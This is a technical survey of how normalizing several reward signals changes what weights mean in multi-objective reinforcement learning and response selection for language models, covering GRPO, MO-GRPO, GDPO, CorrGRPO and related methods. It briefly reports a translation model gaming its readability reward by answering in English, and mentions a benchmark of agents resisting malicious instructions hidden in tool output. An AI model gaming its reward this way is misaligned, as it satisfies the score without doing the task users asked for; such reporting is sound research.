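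### Standardization on a fixed dataset

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a reward model's scores over a stored set of responses. Equal weights then treat a one-standard-deviation increase as equally valuable on every dimension. The data can't support that value judgement, because the standard deviation measures how much the stored responses differ, not how much anyone cares about the difference.

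The choice of responses used for standardization can have perverse effects. Suppose helpfulness scores have a spread of 1 on any set of prompts, while harmlessness scores have a spread of 0.4 on ordinary prompts and 3 on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If the developer standardizes on the ordinary prompts, s₂/s₁ is 0.4 and equal weights select C, the most harmless response. Standardizing on the adversarial prompts instead raises s₂/s₁ to 3, and equal weights select A, the least harmless response, because dividing by a larger spread makes each point of harmlessness count for less.

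Arbitrary prompt constants can also distort the spread. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and its prompt constants have a standard deviation of 3. The spread over the whole dataset is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2, so standardization cuts this reward's influence to less than a third of what it would be without the constants. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's mean score before computing the spread. This is one case where centering matters even for a weighted sum.

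Weights must be applied after standardization to have any effect. If a developer multiplies the raw scores by w first, the mean and standard deviation are also multiplied by w, so w cancels. *RVPO* (2026), which trains language models on lists of yes-or-no criteria, describes this cancellation. Its standard version gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, but applies the weights before standardizing each criterion, so they have no effect. The paper also reports single exploratory runs on medical questions with the weights applied afterwards, which produced no clear winner.

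Standardization protects the weights from a change of units. If a retrained reward model gives scores three times as large, the developer can rescore the stored responses, which triples the spread s and restores the old trade-off rate. This requires keeping the responses as well as the old mean and spread.

### Min-max normalization with known bounds

If a reward has a known minimum and maximum, a developer can map it to the range from 0 to 1:

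(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min)

When s is the full range of each reward, equal weights make the full range of one reward worth as much as the full range of another. Suppose a helpfulness rubric runs from 0 to 10 and a harmlessness rubric from 0 to 3. The normalized scores in the running example add up to 0.4 for A, 0.97 for B and 1.1 for C, so C ranks first. No response scores above 4 on helpfulness, but the rubric's unused levels still increase s, so each point of helpfulness counts for less.

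A trained reward model's scores usually have no natural bounds, so developers estimate a range. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025), Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues scale all rewards "roughly to [0, 1]". Their method, MO-ODPO, trains one policy that takes the weights from its prompt. At each step it draws a weight vector, rounded to one decimal place, and samples two responses from the policy. It labels the response with the higher weighted total as preferred and updates the policy with the DPO loss.

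Gupta and colleagues make the weights sum to one partly so that people can read them as percentages. The percentages apply to rewards measured as fractions of their estimated ranges. At 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, a loss of a tenth of the helpfulness range needs a gain of four tenths of the harmlessness range to offset it. A different estimate of either range would change what 80% means.

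As Lee and colleagues point out, this loss depends only on which of the two totals is higher. Multiplying all the rewards by a common factor therefore has no effect, whereas it would weaken a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The relative scale of the rewards still matters. Suppose the two sampled responses are A and B. With the raw scores, A gets the preferred label at 4 of the 11 possible weight settings, those with a helpfulness weight of at least 0.7. If helpfulness scores were ten times as large, A would get it at 9 of the 11.

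A shared scale doesn't guarantee that changing the weights will spread out the outcomes. In the original experiments, the 11 settings gave outcomes spaced fairly evenly along the front. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method on a different language model with the same kind of scaling, the outcomes were still bunched together after four epochs of training. By their account, a weight can change the label only if the two sampled responses differ on both qualities, and their starting model rarely produced such pairs.

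### Normalization within a batch of candidates

A developer without reliable bounds can normalize scores using statistics from the responses being scored. *OneTrans-GSR* uses the lowest and highest scores among the candidates for one request. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardizes two bonus rewards within each batch and gives each a weight of 0.1, so that they contribute comparably whatever their raw size. But it does not standardize the main quality reward in the same sum, so how much a bonus counts relative to quality still depends on the quality reward's scale.

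When all the candidates answer the same prompt, as in the Swiss-Knife system, this approach has the advantage of removing even a scale factor that differs from prompt to prompt.

When scores are normalized across the candidates being compared, equal weights mean that the full range, or one standard deviation, among those candidates is worth the same on every dimension. If all the candidates have the same harmlessness score, harmlessness doesn't affect the decision. If their scores differ by at most a thousandth of a point, min-max normalization stretches that difference to the full range from 0 to 1. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), which uses min-max normalization to choose among saved versions of a model, warns about this amplification.

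Standardizing the scores of only two candidates removes the size of the difference between them. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that two unequal scores always become +1 and −1 (or ±0.71 with the sample standard deviation). If the only candidates are A, which is more helpful, and B, which is more harmless, A gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and B gets the reverse. They tie at equal weights, and A wins at a helpfulness weight of 0.51. This would still be true if B were 200 points more harmless instead of 2.

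Min-max normalization produces the same tie, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Programmers usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* notes that this number, 10⁻¹² in its case, can break the tie. The added number lowers the top score slightly less on the objective with the larger raw range, so the result depends on the raw units that normalization was supposed to remove.

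### Adding a response nobody would choose

Suppose the system in the running example samples a fourth response, D, with scores of (1, −9). C is as helpful as D and far more harmless, and A and B are better than D on both dimensions. The table gives the sum of each response's two normalized scores, which produces the same ranking as equal weights.

| Response | Min-max, without D | Min-max, with D | Standardized, without D | Standardized, with D |
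|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | **1.75** | −0.27 | **1.56** |
| B | **1.33** | 1.58 | **0.53** | 1.21 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| D | – | 0.00 | – | −2.65 |

D loses by a wide margin under both schemes, but its presence moves the choice from B to A. Adding D leaves the helpfulness range at 3 but widens the harmlessness range from 3 to 12. Under min-max normalization, B's two-point lead over A on harmlessness therefore shrinks from 0.67 to 0.17, while A's one-point lead on helpfulness stays at 0.33. The trade-off rate in raw points rises from 1 to 4. Under standardization, adding D raises the rate to 3.65.

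A less extreme D would also change the choice. With the same helpfulness score, any harmlessness score below −3 is enough under min-max normalization, and any score below about −3.8 is enough under standardization.

This violates a condition that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that whether A ranks above B should depend only on A and B. A weighted sum of raw scores satisfies the condition because each response's total depends only on that response. Normalizing within the candidate set makes each total depend on the other candidates too, since they all help determine the unit. Here, a very harmful candidate makes harmlessness count for less, so the system picks the least harmless of the three reasonable responses.

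Sampling more candidates can have a similar effect. A larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme score, and under min-max normalization a single extreme score stretches the range. If harmlessness scores have a long tail of very bad responses and helpfulness scores don't, equal weights will tend to favour helpfulness more as the number of candidates grows.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove a limit on how much dividing by spreads can change the weights. The limit depends on κ, the largest spread divided by the smallest among the rewards with positive weight. Once the effective weights are rescaled to sum to one, each is between 1/κ and κ times its stated weight. The effective and stated weights are equal only if the spreads are equal or one reward has all the weight.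 With D in the set, κ is 3.65, and equal weights become about 0.79 and 0.21 on the raw scores.

Rownak and colleagues call this a distortion. They are right about their application, a hybrid truck, because they had already put fuel use, battery wear and emissions on a common scale with fixed constants. A developer whose raw points are arbitrary has no such scale to distort, but still has a reason to object to a unit that changes with every batch.

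A fixed reference set prevents the flip. If m and s come from stored responses, adding D to the candidates changes neither of them, and A and B keep their order. However, the reference set becomes outdated as the policy changes. Suppose the developer stored A, B, C and D as typical outputs of an early policy, and later training eliminated responses like D. Under min-max normalization, the harmlessness unit would still be 12 points wide. Harmlessness would keep its low effective weight because of failures the policy no longer makes, and equal weights would still select A. If the developer refreshed the reference set with A, B and C, equal weights would select B. Neither set gives the correct rate, but with a fixed set the rate changes only when the developer decides to change it, and the developer can record the change.

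Fixed bounds can also become too narrow. If a later policy produces scores above the old maximum, their normalized values exceed 1, which does no harm in a weighted sum. But if the developer clips them at 1, further improvement on that dimension no longer increases the sum.

### Normalization among trajectories with similar weights

*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower reference set. It trains a model to control simulated robots using stored trajectories, each scored on objectives such as speed and energy efficiency and labelled with the weight vector of the policy that produced it. The model learns to generate a trajectory from a weight vector and a target return for each objective.

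The simplest approach is to normalize each return by its lowest and highest values in the whole dataset, then set the target to 1 for every objective. But the fastest trajectory is rarely also the most efficient, so reaching all the targets at once is usually impossible. Yuan and colleagues instead take the minimum and maximum from trajectories whose weight vectors lie within a small distance ε of the given one. A target of 1 then means the best return among trajectories with similar priorities. They also tried training a network to predict the best return for each weight vector.

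The three methods were compared by hypervolume, which measures how much of the outcome space a front dominates. Higher values are better, and the units differ between the two robots.

| Dataset | Whole dataset | Predicted best return | Similar weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, amateur | 1.58 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Walker2d, amateur | 4.02 | 4.94 | 5.03 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.48 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Walker2d, expert | 2.70 | 5.18 | 5.20 |

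The reference set matters. On some datasets, the global version also gave similar behaviour for different weights. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to targets that carried little usable information.

In this method, equal weights mean roughly "do as well as the best stored trajectories from policies with equal weights", rather than equal multipliers on the normalized returns. The model's behavior therefore depends on the reward scale those policies used. If the people who collected the data had tripled the speed reward, the trajectories labelled with equal weights would be faster, and normalization would not reveal the change.

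In a weighted sum, the scheme could make an objective count for less when the user raises its weight. Suppose trajectories near equal weights have speeds from 400 to 500 and efficiencies from 100 to 300. At equal weights, one unit of speed is then worth 200/100 = 2 units of efficiency. If trajectories near weights of (0.9, 0.1) have speeds from 700 to 800 and efficiencies from 0 to 20, raising the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the value of one unit of speed to 9 × 20/100 = 1.8 units of efficiency.

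### Rank-like scores

*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) describes systems that replace each reward with its percentile rank among the candidates and add the ranks. Ranks have no units, which prevents a mismatch of scales, but they discard the size of every difference. With equal weights, moving up one place on one dimension offsets moving down one place on another, however large the gaps in reward are. In the running example, A, B and C tie because each response's two ranks have the same sum.

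Extreme scores have limited influence on ranks. D would have the same effect with a harmlessness score of −900 as with −9. But ranks still depend on irrelevant alternatives. If we add a response with scores of (3.5, −1), which is worse than A on both dimensions, A wins outright because the new response ranks between A and B on helpfulness and widens the gap between them by one place.

Lee and colleagues use a softer version. For response j in a batch of n, the score on one reward is

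(1/(n − 1)) Σ σ( τ(rⱼ − rₖ) )

where σ is the logistic function, the sum runs over the other responses k, and τ sets the sharpness. When τ is very large, this is the share of the other responses that j beats. When τ times the gaps is very small, the formula is nearly linear with the same slope for every reward, so the raw scales return. At τ = 1, equal weights select B in the running example with or without D. They still select B if helpfulness is tripled, but they select A if it is multiplied by ten. So the soft rank limits the effect of scale without removing it.

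Of the work covered here, the experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing a batch-based score with min-max normalization on language model rewards. They train the policy on weight vectors chosen by an adversary, which favours those on which the policy currently performs worst. The choice depends on the weighted totals of a batch of eight responses, so a reward with large raw scores would dominate it. They therefore give the adversary soft ranks instead of raw scores. In a second version, they use min-max normalization with each reward's range, following MO-ODPO.

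Lee and colleagues trained both versions on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that often invite harmful answers, using one pair of rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness and another for humour and helpfulness. Averaged over five runs, the two versions' fronts were close for both pairs, even though the rewards in each pair often conflicted. On responses from the model before reinforcement learning, the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, and the humour and helpfulness models 36%. They conclude that soft ranks don't explain their method's good results and are useful mainly because they don't require knowing the reward ranges in advance.

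That conclusion is reasonable, but it applies only to the adversary. The policy trained on the weighted sum of raw rewards in both versions, so switching the normalization changed which weights it trained on, but a user's weights still multiplied the raw rewards. The result doesn't show that a developer could replace soft ranks with min-max normalization in the policy's own reward and keep the same trade-offs.

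### Why similar fronts can hide different weights

Even if both schemes had applied to the policy's reward, similar fronts would not show that equal weights meant the same thing. A front is a set of outcomes, and a plot of it needn't show which weights produced each one. In the running example, sweeping the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 finds A, B and C whether or not helpfulness is tripled, so the two fronts are identical. But equal weights select B before helpfulness is tripled and A afterward.

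Results from robot control show how far the two can diverge. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, normalize among trajectories with similar weights, as MODULI does, and report a preference alignment score alongside hypervolume. The score runs from 0 to 1. It compares the direction from the weight vector to the outcome reached with the direction from the weight vector to a reference outcome on the front. These are the results for the Hopper robot on expert data with gaps in the range of weights:

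| Method | Hypervolume | Preference alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MODULI | 2.07 | 0.43 |
| New policy, after pre-training | 2.01 | 0.92 |
| New policy, after further training on the best trajectories | 2.08 | 0.56 |

The hypervolumes are within 4% of each other, but the policy with the lowest hypervolume has by far the best alignment, so a developer who looked only at hypervolume would have missed the difference in alignment. This case was unusual, since all three methods scored at least 0.89 on alignment in the other 11 tasks in the comparison. Normalization doesn't explain the difference, since the new policy uses the same scheme as MODULI.

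A developer can test whether two schemes give weights the same meaning by using the same weights under both and comparing the outcomes at each setting. The table below can help predict where the outcomes will differ. It assumes that, for schemes that use stored statistics, the developer recomputes those statistics after any change to a reward model.

| Scheme | Changes that have no effect | What it needs | What it hides |
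|---|---|---|---|
| Centering on reference responses | Shifts, including a different one for each prompt | Reference responses for every prompt | How good the references are |
| Standardization on a fixed dataset | Rescaling and uniform shifts | Stored responses to score again | The choice to value one standard deviation equally on every dimension |
| Min-max with known bounds | Rescaling and uniform shifts | Correct bounds | How much of each range real responses use |
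| Min-max or standardization among candidates for one prompt | Rescaling and shifts, even if they differ by prompt | Several varied candidates | Whether the differences among candidates are large or trivial |
| Min-max among trajectories with similar weights | Rescaling and uniform shifts of the stored returns | Many trajectories labelled with weights | The reward scale behind the labels |
| Exact ranks | Any change that keeps the order of scores | A set of responses to rank | The size of every gap |
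| Soft ranks | Uniform shifts | A batch and a value for τ | Differences between gaps that are large compared with 1/τ |

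## Do weights keep their meaning when rewards are normalized during reinforcement learning?

Many reinforcement learning methods for language models normalize rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, at every training step. If a developer adds the weighted rewards and then normalizes the total, the ratio of two weights still determines how many raw points of one reward equal a raw point of the other on each prompt. If the developer normalizes each reward separately and then adds the weighted results, each weight instead sets its reward's share of influence on training. The value of a raw point then changes from prompt to prompt and as the model improves.

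### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most widely used of these methods. For each prompt, it works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, which researchers call rollouts.
2. The reward models score every response, and the system adds the weighted scores to get one total per response.
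3. The system subtracts the group's mean total from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable. Larger advantages have a larger effect.

The division in step 3 applies one number to the whole total, so it can't change how much one reward counts against another. As in any weighted sum, a reward with a much larger spread still dominates. To change this, a system has to normalize each reward before adding them. These are the advantages in the running example at equal weights:

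| Response | GRPO | GRPO, helpfulness tripled | Separate normalization, with or without tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.71 | **0.89** | −0.27 |
| B | **1.41** | 0.51 | **0.53** |
| C | −0.71 | −1.40 | −0.27 |

Under GRPO, tripling the helpfulness scores moves the largest advantage from B to A. When each reward is normalized separately, tripling them has no effect because their spread triples too. As with normalization among candidates at inference, the scale factor cancels even if it differs from prompt to prompt.

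### How strongly each reward drives the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by the correlation between its scores and the advantages. They prove that under GRPO, with very large groups, this correlation is

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, σ is √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1, so their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. The reward with the smaller standard deviation has little effect on what the policy learns.

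MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results. Every reward then has a standard deviation of 1, so if the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the sum. With two rewards, that is 0.71, whatever their original standard deviations.

The paper describes this as an even contribution from all rewards. That is correct for two rewards, or for any number of uncorrelated ones, but it can be wrong for three. If two of three reward models give identical scores and the third is uncorrelated with them, the paper's general formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for each duplicate and 0.45 for the third. Separate normalization removes differences in scale, but a quality scored by two reward models still counts twice.

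Whether dividing by the spread helps also depends on what causes the spread. In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues had an agent choose among 50 options, with three rewards that had similar averages for each option but very different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO learned from all three. Dividing by the spread helped here because the widest spread was mostly noise. In a real reward model, a wide spread may instead reflect large differences in quality.

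### The translation experiment

Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A language model then compared the translations with those of the model before training. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the sum of the two rewards added:

| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Win rate |
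|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to raise its readability score by answering in English instead of translating. MO-GRPO avoided this and improved both scores slightly.

But GRPO did better on the stated objective, an equally weighted sum of raw scores. It optimized the sum as weighted, but equal weights suited these two rewards poorly. Normalizing each reward separately helped by changing their effective ratio.

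Two further tests support this reading. In a version with Chinese, GRPO had a win rate of 33.2% and MO-GRPO 71.7%. When the readability reward included a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%, so the penalty removed most of the gap. In the other test, the researchers normalized rewards with a fixed mean and spread from an older translation dataset instead of recomputing them for each group. This also prevented the exploitation. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, but add that fixed statistics may not suit other data.

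Ichihara and colleagues' experiment on following instructions shows that the better ratio isn't always obvious. One reward measured general quality and tended to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. With a small Qwen model, GRPO raised quality from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome because both rewards matter, but a user who cares mostly about quality would prefer the GRPO model.

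### What GRPO hides by adding first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward separately. It then multiplies the normalized rewards by their weights, adds them, and normalizes the sum across all the prompts in the batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

The GDPO paper mainly argues that GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights. If one response passes neither test and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO's advantages are the same. GDPO's advantages in the second case are −1.41 and 1.41 before the final batch normalization, twice as large as in the first, so the policy gets a stronger signal from a response that passes both tests.

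This is a real loss, but it affects the size of the update, not the balance between the rewards. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that under GRPO, with the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage depends on its scores only through their weighted total. Two responses with different strengths but equal totals therefore get the same advantage. They treat this as another defect, and report better image captions with separate normalization. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat equal totals as equally good. If a developer chose the weights as trade-off rates between raw points, separate normalization breaks ties the developer intended.

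A simpler change is to stop dividing by the spread of the total reward. Liu and colleagues tried this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

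The division doesn't change the ratio of the weights on any prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts, which probably explains at least part of the 0% result. If all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, only their format varies, and dividing by this small spread gives format a full-sized advantage. Without the division, such prompts count for little compared with prompts where correctness varies by several points.

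GRPO can also change the balance between rewards over a whole training set. Suppose the responses to one prompt differ only in helpfulness, with a spread of 1, and the responses to another differ only in harmlessness, with a spread of 5. GRPO gives both prompts advantages of about the same size, so even with equal weights, a point of harmlessness counts about a fifth as much as a point of helpfulness.

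### Changing the weights in GDPO

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing a reward's weight has the effect a developer would expect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share didn't always rise as the weight fell, and only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. Liu and colleagues attribute this to short answers being much easier to write than correct ones.

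The break-even calculation from the running example shows how big this difference is. At equal weights, GRPO reduced overlong responses on AIME from 85.6% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Gaining 83.5 points on length and losing 5.2 on correctness raises the weighted total whenever the length weight is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06, and all four weights in the experiment were well above this. This ratio is an average, though, and the last few cuts in length may reduce accuracy more than the first ones, which could be why 0.25 had an effect.

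Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. If its weight is w, the total reward is 0 for a wrong answer of any length, 1 for a long correct answer, and 1 + w for a short correct answer, so w only affects the choice between long and short correct answers. With this reward, lowering w from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses under both methods, on AIME and on the easier MATH problems.

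At equal weights, the new reward also raised AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7% and overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Redefining the reward therefore had a much larger effect than halving its weight.

### What separate normalization costs

Normalizing each reward separately gives each raw point of reward i a weight of wᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is that reward's spread among the responses to one prompt. This spread differs between prompts and changes during training, so the weights don't set a single trade-off rate between raw rewards.

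The effect is easiest to see with a pass-or-fail reward. If the policy passes with probability p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that dividing by the spread multiplies the gradient of the pass rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)) in an idealized setting with very large groups. They also give a formula for finite groups, which produces the last column here:

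| Pass rate | Weight per raw point, very large groups | Average weight, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0w | 1.9w |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6w | 3.3w |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1w | 3.7w |

The averages for groups of 16 are lower at extreme pass rates because all the responses in a group often get the same score. The spread is then zero, and so is every response's advantage on that reward. At a pass rate of 99%, all 16 responses pass in 85% of groups. If exactly one fails, its advantage is −3.9 and the others get 0.26 each.

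The GDPO experiment used groups of 16. With groups of that size, if 99% of the responses to a prompt are short enough and 50% are correct, a length weight of 0.25 acts like a weight of about 0.5 on raw scores, relative to a correctness weight of 1. Normalization may therefore partly undo a developer's attempt to lower the weight on an easy reward.

With very large groups, adding separately normalized pass-or-fail rewards amounts to maximizing

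Σᵢ wᵢ · 2 arcsin(√pᵢ)

instead of the weighted sum of pass rates. At equal weights, raising the harmlessness pass rate on a prompt from 95% to 99% offsets a fall in helpfulness from 50% to about 38%. In a plain sum of pass rates, it would offset a fall of only four points.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this transformation to the plain pass rate. They point out that for a single reward, a sufficiently flexible policy would have the same optimum either way, because a pass rate of 100% maximizes any increasing function of the pass rate. But if two rewards conflict, so that no policy can reach 100% on both, the transformation can change which compromise is best.

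Dividing by a small spread can also amplify noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and two rewards, one of which the policy has almost mastered. Random differences of 0.05 on that reward become normalized differences of 1.41, nearly as large as a genuine advantage of 1.73 on the other reward, which reverses the ranking of two responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. When GRPO divides by the spread, the minimum noise in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so prompts with little variation in reward get especially noisy updates.

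Some developers have reported poor results in practice. *What Broke & Why* describes four attempts at GDPO-style normalization, none of which beat a simpler baseline, and attributes this to the other rewards diluting the correctness signal. This is weak evidence, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that adding a prediction reward for language model agents made training collapse under GRPO. Normalizing this reward separately and capping its contribution prevented the collapse, but the agents still did worse than comparable baselines.

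*PersonalPlan* (2026), a system that plans programming lessons, modifies the normalization. It sets a normalized reward to zero when the reward's spread falls below a threshold, which prevents trivial differences from being magnified. It also leaves the penalty for breaking hard rules unnormalized so that the penalty keeps its size. This helps when only some responses break a rule. A penalty that all the responses share still cancels, because GRPO then subtracts the group mean from the total reward.

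*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces standardization with a quantile-based method, because standardization is fragile when rewards are binary, skewed or full of ties. This method compresses extreme gaps, which stops one outlier from dominating a group. As a result, the value of a raw point depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on the prompt.

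### Keeping the raw weights: CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's weighted total and change only the number that divides it. Instead of the spread of the total, they use

√( Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ )

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between rewards i and j, and each reward's correlation with itself is 1. For two uncorrelated rewards this is √2, and for two that always agree it is 2, whatever their scales. If a developer accidentally includes the same reward twice and uses no others, the total deviation doubles but so does the denominator, and the advantages stay the same.

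All responses to a prompt share this denominator, so the weights keep their ratio in raw points. Hu and colleagues prove that, apart from any KL penalty, each prompt's update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. In one of their examples, two small-scale rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and a third reward has a much larger scale. GRPO divides by about 3.9 and CorrGRPO by about 2.3, so CorrGRPO's update is 1.7 times as large. Normalizing each reward separately would instead make a point on either small-scale reward count about nine times as much as a point on the large-scale one.

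CorrGRPO can also keep the balance between prompts closer to the stated weights. In the earlier case, where one prompt's responses differ only in helpfulness and another's only in harmlessness, its denominator is 1 for both prompts. The advantages keep their original spreads of 1 and 5, so a raw point counts equally on both. The balance still shifts somewhat when the correlations between rewards differ from prompt to prompt.

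The largest test used seven rewards for writing code, with weights from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. These are the average shares of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

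CorrGRPO also beat GRPO by 1.8 to 2.7 points on tool calling. In a third test, agents had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool output. On one security benchmark, a score combining both goals rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for one model, but by only 1.3 and 3.3 points for the other two. On another benchmark, one of the three models did slightly worse than with GRPO. Hu and colleagues compared their method with GDPO only on coding.

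GRPO and CorrGRPO use the same trade-off rates on each prompt, so CorrGRPO's gains over GRPO must come from the size of the updates, including how much each prompt counts. These results therefore don't show that raw weights express priorities better than normalized ones. The coding rewards also all ran from 0 to 1, with weights chosen for that scale. A developer who combines reward models with arbitrary scales has less reason to preserve the raw weights.

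### Two meanings of a weight

Rownak and colleagues write that "each placement preserves one object and distorts the other." Suppose the weights are 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. Under GRPO and CorrGRPO, one raw point of harmlessness offsets four raw points of helpfulness on the same prompt. Under MO-GRPO with weights, or GDPO, one standard deviation of harmlessness offsets four standard deviations of helpfulness, and if the rewards are uncorrelated, harmlessness correlates with the advantage four times as strongly as helpfulness does.

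The raw trade-off rate is worth preserving if the raw points are meaningful, as they were for the hybrid truck that Rownak and colleagues studied. With reward models trained on comparisons, the rate may be an accident of training. Normalizing each reward separately removes that accidental rate, but it makes a reward's influence depend on how much its scores vary across the current policy's responses, which isn't a measure of importance either.

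### Weights that change with progress

Two recent methods change the weights deliberately as training goes on. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure how close each reward's batch average is to its maximum. This saturation s is 0 at the lowest possible score and 1 at the highest. After normalizing each reward separately, they replace its weight with

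wᵢ(1 − sᵢ)^γ

where γ controls how quickly the weight falls as the reward nears its maximum. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO. At γ = 0.75, with equal stated weights of 1, a format reward at 95% saturation gets a weight of 0.11 and a correctness reward at 50% gets 0.59.

For pass-or-fail rewards, this counteracts the high weights that separate normalization produces when the pass rate is near 100%. If every prompt has the same pass rate s and groups are large, a reward with stated weight w has a weight per raw point of w(1 − s)^γ/√(s(1 − s)). At γ = 0.5 this simplifies to w/√s, which approaches w as the pass rate approaches 100%. With a larger γ, the weight falls towards zero.

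The change can reverse whether training encourages a response. Suppose a response has a normalized advantage of 1 on format and −0.5 on correctness. With equal weights under GDPO, its total is positive, so training makes it more likely. With saturations of 95% for format and 50% for correctness, the total becomes negative when γ is above 0.30.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one reward for correct answers and one for short responses. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

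| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The saturation-aware method is clearly better than GRPO, with much higher accuracy at almost the same response length. It also beat SAW by 2.5 points, but each method had only two or three training runs, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.7 points. Its responses are more accurate than GDPO's but 76% longer, so someone who wanted short answers might prefer GDPO.

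Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and reduced the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. So γ acts like another weight, which a user can't see from the stated weights alone. The declared maximum also matters, because if a rubric includes top scores that no response can reach, its saturation stays low and its weight stays high even after the policy has learned all it can.

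SAW, the stage-aware method from He and colleagues, makes each reward's weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the reward's spread divided by its mean over the batch. A low value is supposed to indicate that the policy has nearly mastered the reward. SAW applies the weights to the raw rewards in GRPO and to the normalized rewards in GDPO. In GDPO, multiplying by the spread roughly cancels the division by it during normalization, so the weight per raw point is approximately proportional to one over the mean.

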